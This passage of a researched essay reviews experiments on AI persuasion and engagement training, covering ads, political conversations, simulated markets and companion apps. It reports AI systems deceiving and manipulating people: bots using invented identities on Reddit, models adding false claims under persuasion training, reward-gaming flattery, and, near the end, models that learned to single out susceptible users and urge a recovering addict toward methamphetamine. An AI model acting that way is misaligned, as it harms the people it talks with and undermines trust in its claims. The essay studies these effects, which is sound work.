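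The fine-tuned model won a delta with 9% of its comments, the generic models with 17%, and the personalized models with 18%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. The 3% is an average over everyone who comments, so exceeding it does not show that a model has passed the human limit. The abstract also compares the AI with individual users, including experts who had each earned at least 30 deltas. The generic models did better than about 96% of these experts, and the fine-tuned model did better than about 75%. About one expert in four was therefore at least as persuasive as the model trained on successful human comments, which is roughly what the ceiling argument implies.

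That reading needs some caution. The fine-tuned model was far from a pure copy of human writers, because it started from the commercially trained GPT-4o and learned only from comments that had worked. It also wrote 16 drafts for every post, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. The other two conditions used a mixture of three models, so the fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the lower rate. The sample was also small. After the researchers dropped posts that users had deleted, 478 remained, or about 160 per condition if the split was even. The intervals for the fine-tuned model (5% to 14%) and the generic models (12% to 23%) overlap.

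The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorized. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots took on invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of the deltas may therefore reflect false claims to personal experience, which are manipulation by almost any definition. A human commenter who did not lie would have been at a disadvantage.

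The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the university stood by that approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, according to *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The percentages therefore rest on a short abstract that the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running.

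### How a pure copy could pass its demonstrators

Even a model trained without rewards might persuade better than any of the people it copied. However, *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a ceiling on performance.

**Pooling knowledge.** Suppose Anna persuades 40% of people when she argues about tax and 20% when she argues about immigration, and Ben does the reverse. Over both topics, each of them averages 30%. If each writes half of the messages on each topic, a faithful copy also averages 30%. But people tend to write about what they know. If Anna writes 90% of the messages about tax and Ben 90% of those about immigration, the copy persuades

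0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

of people on either topic. It is still slightly worse than the better of the two on each topic, but it beats them both overall, and it needs no trick with the temperature setting to do so.

This is the skill selection that Abreu and colleagues describe. They proved that it requires demonstrators to appear more often in the data where they do better. They also tested it by training a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. Each expert knew as little as 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model answered accurately across all the subjects. A model can also combine a fact that only one expert knows with a fact that only another knows to answer a question neither could, which they call skill generalization.

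Pooled knowledge should help a persuader that relies on bringing up many facts. The experiment with the constrained AI suggests that the gain is modest, at least on familiar topics. That AI knew far more than any debater, yet it had no measurable advantage when both wrote 55 to 59 words at a time. However, the debaters had prepared for the ten issues. Pooled knowledge would probably help more on a subject that the human persuader had never looked into.

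**Averaging out mistakes.** The chess models described earlier beat the players they learned from because, at a low temperature, they dropped the blunders that only a few players made. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model can outperform a single demonstrator. If she usually makes the right choice but sometimes picks at random, a copy that always makes her most common choice will do better. Abreu and colleagues found the same effect with 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of their facts right. The model reached over 80% accuracy at the lowest temperature but stayed close to the experts' level at normal temperature.

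The experts in that test made their mistakes independently, but human persuaders share many of theirs, such as arguing from their own values instead of the listener's. A majority vote keeps any mistake that most people make. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their result concerns the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. A model that copied human debaters and improved on them only by removing errors would be more consistent than any of them, and so somewhat better, but it would use arguments that people have met before.

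A language model differs from a human persuader in how many conversations it can hold at once. It also doesn't get tired, but this made no difference to the quality of persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where human persuaders who held several conversations in a row did not get worse as they went on.

### Does scale matter more than skill?

Some writers think that this advantage in numbers is the real danger, and that comparing AI with the best human persuaders is something of a distraction. In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna argues that AI persuasion is worrying even if AI is no more persuasive than people, because it is easy to deploy on a huge scale, but only for those with the money and technology to build it. A few powerful actors could therefore come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", his term for the stock of arguments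 that a society uses to discuss its problems, even if every argument they put forward was honest.

McKenna also doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people, because people are naturally watchful for signs of untrustworthiness. The newer experiments' comparisons with human experts count against that view. The experiments fit better with his broader point that opinions are hard to change, since less than two points of the AI's effect remained after ten months.

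The number of conversations matters a great deal. The canvassers in the experiments had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so an assistant that has a million conversations a day has about a hundred careers' worth each day. By comparison, removing the limit on throughput raised the effect of each conversation from about 9.7 points to 13.9, a factor of about 1.4.

Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion in general, noting that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness. They add that even if everyone had equal access to the models, power could flow to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for.

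Scale has limits too. A chatbot can hold a million persuasive conversations a day only if people are willing to have them, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger's chatbot. Political persuaders would also compete with each other for the same attention. Cheap persuasion might even help a small charity against a richer rival.

These obstacles matter less for tutors and companions, because their users come to them willingly and keep coming back. For these products, user growth easily outweighs a limit on each conversation. A company that accepted the throughput limit and then doubled its users would have about 1.4 times its previous total influence.

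## How much more influence does training on results produce?

The assistants that beat the debaters and canvassers had gone through several kinds of training, so it's unclear how much of their success came from training on results. Measuring that requires comparing two versions of one model on the same job, one trained to copy examples and one trained on measured effects. Advertising companies have run the largest comparisons of this kind, because every click gives them a measurement.

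### Clicks on Facebook

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types an ad, a language model suggests rewordings, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. The first models behind the tool learned by imitation. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a successor called AdLlama on clicks:

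1. They collected old ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. A difference in click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) then comes from the wording or from chance.
2. They paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. This gave about 7 million pairs, using only texts with at least 2,000 views.
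3. They trained a reward model on the pairs, so that it gives higher scores to texts that are more likely to win.
4. They had the language model write new ads, scored them with the reward model, and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ads more common.

In step 3, if r is the score, the probability that text A beats text B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Step 4 then maximizes the average of

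r(ad) − β × KL − α × length.

The second term uses KL divergence to keep the model close to a reference version of itself. The third term counters the model's tendency to write overlong ads. Even with these terms, if training went on too long, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model and a few human judges to choose a version from before that point.

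From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or an imitation model built on the same 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Over the ten weeks, the advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296). That is an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The estimate's standard error is compatible with an increase of anywhere from just under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, but no more ads.

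The imitation model was not a strong baseline. It had learned from rewrites by a larger language model and by hired contractors, who followed instructions such as "make actionable", rather than from the work of top copywriters. It had also never seen the 7 million comparisons, so the test can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of having much more information about which ads work. The additional variations may have helped too, because Meta's delivery system favours whichever version performs best and had more to choose from.

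Other features of the test probably made the measured gain smaller than it could have been. The average covers all the direct-response ads (ads that ask for a click, purchase or other action) that these advertisers created, including those for which they ignored the AI's suggestions. On new pairs of ads, the reward model picked the better-performing ad only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AdLlama was also trained on a single round of old data and never on how its own ads performed.

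Clicks are a stand-in for sales. Meta used them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, but an ad that promises too much can attract clicks without leading to sales. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of whether the ads became less honest. The test is also more than two years old, and a company today would start with a model that writes much better than Llama 2, so the training might produce a smaller gain.

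### Copying the winners

Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, tested something close to an imitation model that copies only the ads that did well, which Meta hadn't tested. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had versions of one 7-billion-parameter model write titles for a million products. Each title ran alongside the existing human-written one for two weeks.

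| How the model learned to write titles | Products on which it beat the human title | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| A simple prompt and no further training | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of a good title for a similar product | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the AI title that had won the most clicks for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Preference optimization on winning and losing titles | 56.0% | +3.48% |
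| The same, with more weight on large and repeatable wins | 60.2% | +4.76% |

The last two methods are forms of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the model on pairs of texts, making it more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser, compared with a reference version of the model. The weighted form counts a pair more heavily if the winner led by a wide margin and if it also won in a second group of users.

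The model that imitated good titles was almost level with people, roughly as expected from the ceiling argument. Training a model to copy the winning titles raised clicks by roughly another 1.5%, and the best preference method added nearly 4% on top of that. The total gap between imitation and outcome optimization is therefore about 5%, not far from Meta's 6.7%. This gap may understate the value of training on results, because some of the titles the imitating model copied had been included in the collection because they had already won many clicks.

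The gain shrank when Alibaba began using the weighted method for all its traffic. Clicks rose by 1.11% over the human titles, and advertising revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. Judging by these two platforms, a company that refuses to train on clicks might give up between 1% and 7% of them. On a very large platform, even 1% of clicks can be worth a lot of money, but gaining them hardly gives the company a new kind of power over shoppers.

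### Changing political opinions

People rarely change a political opinion without some argument, whereas they can click on an ad in a moment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training in live conversations. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with an AI and rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

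In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making a small and a large open model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters) more persuasive. The first was imitation: they fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. The second used a reward model, which was GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. Llama drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to move their opinion most. Some versions of Llama had one treatment, some both and some neither.

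Imitation added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero (p = 0.23). Selection added 2.32 points. Combining them gave no detectable bonus.

For comparison, lifting the limit on length and speed added about 4.2 points in the later experiments with debaters. A gain of 2.32 points corresponds to a nearly thirtyfold increase in training compute on the researchers' fitted line between persuasiveness and computing power. Selection raised the small Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That is worrying if it means anyone with a modest computer can have a highly persuasive model, although GPT-4o still did the judging in this case.

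The persuaders in the 9,000 dialogues were AI models, so the imitation result shows that a model gains little from copying successful AI persuaders. It is not direct evidence about copying successful people. Imitation added almost nothing even though the dialogues were chosen because the persuasion had worked, which meant that the training used some information about results.

Selection did much less for frontier models, meaning the most advanced commercial ones at the time, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It made no difference to them in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 in the third, for a combined gain of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, so the reward model has less to choose between. (How the gain from selection depends on the number of drafts is a mathematical question that belongs with the design of safer systems.)

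The developers' own training may also have already captured part of the gain. The researchers tested two releases of GPT-4o that they believed to be the same size, and the March 2025 release was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, a bigger improvement than the researchers' own reward model achieved. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the releases, so the difference might come from rewards or from something else.

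Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could, which is about as much as the reward model added. A model trained only by imitation could follow such an instruction too, so a ban on training for persuasion would not prevent this gain. But the researchers knew which instruction to prefer only because they had tried eight strategies on thousands of people, and choosing a prompt by its measured effect is a manual form of outcome optimization.

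### An experiment with the opposite result

In an experiment with 835 Americans, training a model to imitate arguments made its writing more persuasive, but preference optimization did not. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages and tested the texts it wrote after each stage. They first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they applied identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, to pairs of arguments from the same dataset, where one argument in each pair had persuaded readers more than the other.

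Each participant read texts on ten political issues, all from one model or all neutral, and rated their agreement before and after.

| Text | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Model after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Model after preference optimization | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitation raised the change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference optimization added another 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.81).

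The disagreement about imitation probably stems largely from the different starting models. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold ordinary conversations and were instructed to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, so fine-tuning it on proper arguments may have partly repaired the damage from that training. Testing the model without the fine-tuning would have shown how much, but they explain that it wouldn't do the task.

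The American and British experiments may also disagree because of their formats. Participants in the American experiment read a fixed text, while in the British one the reward model selected a reply at every turn of a conversation. Conversation is also more persuasive in general. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it.

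The methods also used the data differently. Selection picks the best of 12 new drafts for each conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues used preference optimization offline, meaning that the model learned from a fixed set of old pairs and nobody scored its new texts. The pairs came from arguments the model had already been trained on in the previous stage, so it may have had little left to learn from them.

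Alibaba's experience suggests that data quality matters a great deal. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues applied DPO to 50,000 pairs, and the resulting titles beat the human ones on only 42.1% of products. They blamed unreliable pairs, since many titles had too few views to show which was better. In the main test, with 500,000 pairs, DPO's titles won on 56.0%. A failure with a small set of pairs is therefore weak evidence that training on results can't work.

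The American experiment is also too small to rule out a real benefit from preference optimization. The reported means and spreads give a 95% interval for its effect from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06 on the agreement scale. The imitation-trained model's advantage over neutral text was 0.12, so a gain of 0.06 would make it 50% more persuasive. Selection improved the small Llama by about the same proportion in the British experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that they have not shown the two training stages to be equivalent. They did not preregister the study, and some of their follow-up estimates fit poorly with the raw averages. Those estimates put preference optimization behind imitation at low, medium and high initial agreement, although its raw average was slightly higher.

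I would put more weight on the British result because of its size and because its design separated the two treatments cleanly.

But neither experiment trained a model by reinforcement learning on its own conversations with real people. Choosing among drafts can only find the best reply that the model was already likely to write, whereas repeated training could lead it to write replies it would otherwise almost never have written. How much this would increase a model's influence on people is still unknown.

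### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The two treatments of the Llama models had opposite effects on accuracy. Selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, and imitation raised it by 4.89. A developer choosing between them would be choosing between a more persuasive model and a more truthful one. (Imitation may have improved accuracy partly because some of the dialogues came from more capable models.)

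Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. When the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such an AI would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

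The evidence suggests that falsehoods do not persuade better than facts. In one condition, the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which could be chance). Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones did not persuade better. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, offers a possible explanation for the false claims. A model that has to produce more and more facts may eventually run out of reliable ones and fall back on weaker material.

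If that is right, a developer could remove many of the false claims without losing much persuasion. Rewarding only accurate claims would still reduce persuasion somewhat if the supply of good facts runs out. But the number of claims explains only part of the gain. The reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation, and across prompts each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for roughly a third of a point out of the 2.32. The rest must come from other features of the replies it chose, such as which facts they used or how they answered the other person.

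For a human-level limit, the loss of accuracy matters as well as the gain in influence. Someone who hears seven false claims in ten minutes may be worse off than someone who hears one, even if both change their mind by the same amount. The AI can make false claims without intending to deceive, because its training rewards changing people's opinions and doesn't penalize false claims that go unnoticed.

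### Simulated markets

The same problem turned up in experiments where models competed for simulated customers, voters and readers. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played the audience as 20 characters with different biographies, who read two competing messages and chose one.

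El and Zou trained each model on those of its own messages that most of the characters preferred. The formula is the same as in imitation training, but this is outcome optimization because the characters' preferences determined which messages the model learned from. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message.

With text feedback, the trained models won an average of 53.2% of contests against their untrained versions in sales, 54.0% in elections and 55.0% on social media. GPT-4o flagged more dishonest or harmful content after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. A post about a bombing raised the death toll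 from 78 to 80.

The abstract reports more dramatic figures, with a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that a trained model won 56.3% of its contests, not that a shop sold 6.3% more. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. According to the detailed results, the two figures also come from different versions of the training, and the version that won 56.3% of contests had a 5.7% rise in deception. The election figures likewise combine a gain by Llama with increases in disinformation and populism by Qwen.

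After text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests, and the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while it won slightly more often. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.27% with almost no improvement in its win rate. So persuasiveness and dishonesty don't always increase together.

El and Zou ran one check with real people. Participants saw product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and the check did not cover elections or social media. The experiment also used untrained models as its baseline rather than a model that copies skilled salespeople, so it shows how much competition for an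 audience can add to a commercial assistant's influence, but not how far the result exceeds human ability.

### Later experiments and field tests

More recent work supports the general worry, with some complications. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for persuasion can produce misaligned behaviour without instructions to misbehave, and that safeguards can reduce this behaviour. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes strategic deception by AI agents in simulated bargaining, and warns that such deception could also arise wherever companies train and deploy agents to maximize financial gain.

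Deception isn't always an advantage, however. In simulated bidding contests, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents often deceived even without permission. Explicit permission made GPT-5 deceive more heavily but did not help it win. Some of the stronger models did worse with permission, winning 66% of contests instead of 80%. These agents had not yet adapted to the competition, and the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*, suggests that deception may be more effective once they do.

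Much also depends on what the company rewards. *R^3* (2026) describes a system that rewrites advertisements to comply with the rules. Its training rewarded compliance, small edits and fluent text, but not clicks. In a three-day test on a live advertising platform, it did better on compliance than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, and advertisers adopted its suggestions 21% more often in relative terms. The test shows that outcome optimization can improve a product without aiming at the reader's behaviour, although following the rules is not the same as being honest.

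Copying can also bring large gains when the starting model is poor at the task. *PushGen* (2025) reports that a model's push notifications beat the existing system's 44% of the time before fine-tuning and 83% after. Those figures seem to come from a reward model's predictions, so they are weaker evidence than the live tests at Meta and Alibaba.

The table lists the main comparisons. The gains are in different units, and only the experiments on political conversation and simulated markets measured honesty.

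| Task and audience | Baseline | Gain from training or selecting on results | Measured loss of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook ads, real users | Model copying synthetic and contractor-written ads | 6.7% higher click-through rate | No measurement |
| Alibaba product titles, real shoppers | Human-written titles | 4.76% higher click-through rate in the trial, 1.11% across all traffic | No measurement |
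| Political conversations, UK participants | Same models without reward-model selection | 2.32 points for Llama models, 0.63 for frontier models | 2.22 percentage points fewer accurate claims (Llama models) |
| Political texts, US participants | Same model after imitation training | None detectable (0.03 standard deviations) | No measurement |
| Sales pitches by Llama, simulated customers | Untrained model | Won 55.9% of contests | Misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60% |
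| Campaign statements by Llama, simulated voters | Untrained model | Won 54.9% of contests | Disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media posts by Qwen, simulated users | Untrained model | Won 57.5% of contests | Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media posts by Llama, simulated users | Untrained model | Won 52.4% of contests | None: disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% |

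## Do assistants trained for engagement win users?

A companion app or a tutor makes money only if people keep coming back, unlike an ad, which needs only one click. Testing whether engagement training brings people back requires a live product with many users. Chai Research and Meta each have one, and both have published results showing real gains. However, Chai's test started from a weak model, and the training signal that produced the longest conversations improved user retention the least.

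### A companion app's test in 2023

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. In 2023 it tested whether selecting replies for engagement keeps more users than imitation alone. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how they went about it:

1. They took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue data had made it bland.
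2. They labelled millions of the app's past replies by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking. In another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. A third version required both.
3. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels.
4. In the live app, GPT-J drafted several replies to each message (four by default), and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.
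5. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days, and gave another group GPT-J without a reward model. Each group had at least 10,000 people.

Retention is the share of a group that still uses the app on a given day.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
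| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that lengthening conversations by up to 70% translated into a rise of more than 30% in retention. The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the version with the longest conversations raised retention the least.

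A user who asks for a different reply is judging a single message immediately, so a system that learns only from that button is myopic. It still achieved most of the gain in retention while barely lengthening conversations. In this test, a developer who counted rejected replies but refused to reward long conversations would therefore have given up little of that gain. The developer would still be training on users' reactions, though, rather than relying on imitation.

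Selection may have helped mainly by removing bad replies. When the team trained reward models on star ratings, avoiding replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 10%. Aiming for the top rating of four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance. A 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 wrote many bad replies. Today's models write fewer, so the same method would probably lengthen conversations less now.

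Training on better examples also closed part of the gap. Pygmalion, another developer's version of GPT-J, was fine-tuned on different data from Chai's own version. Without a reward model, its conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's version. Adding a reward model to Chai's version lengthened conversations by 37%, and using Pygmalion with a reward model lengthened them by 54%. A company that limits its training to imitation can therefore still compete by choosing better demonstrators.

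A limit on speed might drive away more users. Irvine and colleagues delayed the chatbot's replies and found that one extra second shortened conversations by 3% and two seconds by 6%. The throughput cap that brought an AI down to the level of coached debaters made it wait about 92 seconds before each message. Users who expect instant replies may well leave for a rival that provides them. But nobody has tried a delay that long on a companion app, and people do wait minutes for a friend to text back.

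The paper is an unpolished preprint with a few numbers left blank, and it gives only relative changes in retention. A 30% improvement could mean that retention rose from 10% of users to 13%, or from 50% to 65%.

Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters against OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Each small model used a reward model to select its replies, and each did worse on engagement than GPT-3.5. But when the app picked one of the three at random to write each reply, the mixture beat GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention. The random choice used no information about the user's reactions, so a company could also mix imitation-trained models. Chai did not test the mixture without reward models, so it is unknown whether that would work as well.

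### What a lead in retention is worth

A small difference in retention can become a large difference in users. The following example uses invented numbers. Two products each gain 100,000 new users a month. The first keeps 60% of its users from one month to the next. The second keeps 78%, which is 30% more. If A is the number of new users each month and r is the share the product keeps, then

users next month = r × users this month + A.

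The total stops changing when the product loses as many users as it gains, which happens at

A / (1 − r).

The first product settles at 100,000 / 0.40, or 250,000 users, and the second at 100,000 / 0.22, or about 455,000. The second product has 82% more users from a 30% advantage in monthly retention because the advantage applies again every month. The first product still has 36% of the people who joined two months ago, and the second has 61%.

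This assumes that sign-ups stay constant, neither product takes users from the other, and a user who has stayed for a year is as likely to leave as one who joined last month. It also assumes that the 30% advantage never fades, which Chai's result does not show. Its users' retention was 30% higher on day 30, and the advantage had grown with the logarithm of time, which is much slower than monthly compounding. If it kept growing at that pace, it would be at most about 36% after two months, compared with 69% in the simple example.

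| How the second product's advantage develops | Users it settles at | Lead over the first product |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps 30% more of its users every month | about 455,000 | 82% |
| It keeps 30% more in the first month, then the same share as its rival | 295,000 | 18% |
| Its advantage grows with the logarithm of time, as in Chai's test | at most about 305,000 | 22% |

A lead of about 20% is probably the better summary of Chai's measurements. A company that trails by that much is still at a serious disadvantage, because it has to pay for the same computing and advertising with revenue from fewer subscriptions. The lead could grow through word of mouth, but it would disappear if a rival copied the method.

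### Meta's tests on social characters

Meta lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the underlying model through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. In each test, Meta gave the new version to a random share of users for seven days and compared their use with that of people on the existing version. It measured breadth (roughly how often people used the characters during the week) and depth (the amount of use among those who used them at all).

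Seven of the eight versions did better than their predecessors. The largest gains for a single version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta had already trained the earlier models for engagement, so these figures don't measure the improvement over a model that only imitates human conversation. They do show that engagement was still improving after several rounds. Letting the characters make pictures added about 2% to breadth, so some of the gains did not come from persuasive or charming text. The tests lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether people stay for months.

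Meta's main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. The company also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or press thumbs-up, but it found these too easy to exploit and used them only to help choose training examples. One reason was that people tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model rewarded for thumbs-up learns to flatter.

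Even the more careful method failed once, with the twelfth version. The reward model scored that version as the best so far, rating its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. With real users, it had no noticeable effect on breadth and lowered depth by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that users liked, and from then on they aimed to keep the win rate below 65%.

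A second team at Meta did train the company's general assistant, Meta AI, directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would attach a heart emoji to a reply, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users gave 9.7% more hearts when the heart reward had a small weight. They gave 28% more when it had a larger weight, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

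Training on approval made the assistant more cheerful, and the extra hearts came mostly from role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Training raised the share of replies with that word from 0.7% to 2.8%. It also made the assistant worse at holding a conversation, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn to someone who hadn't finished.

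The commercial value of the hearts is also doubtful. Han and colleagues picked them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase adds only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%. The test did not measure retention.

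### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI had the same problem more publicly. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become so flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good.

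Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that, according to their sources, people in that trial who received the flattering version were more likely to return to it daily. If so, OpenAI withdrew a model that increased engagement, which shows that a company can choose to give up engagement. However, OpenAI did so under heavy public criticism, and a less obvious form of flattery might have gone unnoticed.

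In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave paying customers access to the old model again. The protest is good evidence that some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but a poor guide to how many. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription couldn't choose it, but most people had evidently switched to other models.

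In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people finish what they came to do, though it does look at whether they return. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced unusually strong competition. One of his goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Such a target can favour the more flattering of two candidate models even if the developer doesn't intend to make people dependent.

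### Training on ratings from susceptible users

The flattering GPT-4o was easy to notice because it flattered nearly everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied manipulation that is harder to notice. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking a trip. Some of these users gave good ratings to manipulative or harmful replies, and the models reliably learned to produce them. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

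The models learned to manipulate users even when only 2% of them were susceptible. They identified the susceptible users from signs in the conversation, manipulated them, and behaved normally with everyone else.

This is unsurprising, because outcome optimization doesn't require the model to treat people alike. Suppose a manipulative reply raises a susceptible user's average rating from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers everyone else's. A model that used it on everyone would get a lower average rating overall. A model that can recognise the susceptible 2% can use it only on them, which raises their ratings by 0.4 and the overall average by 0.008. A company comparing this model with one that never uses the reply would see a very slight improvement and no complaints.

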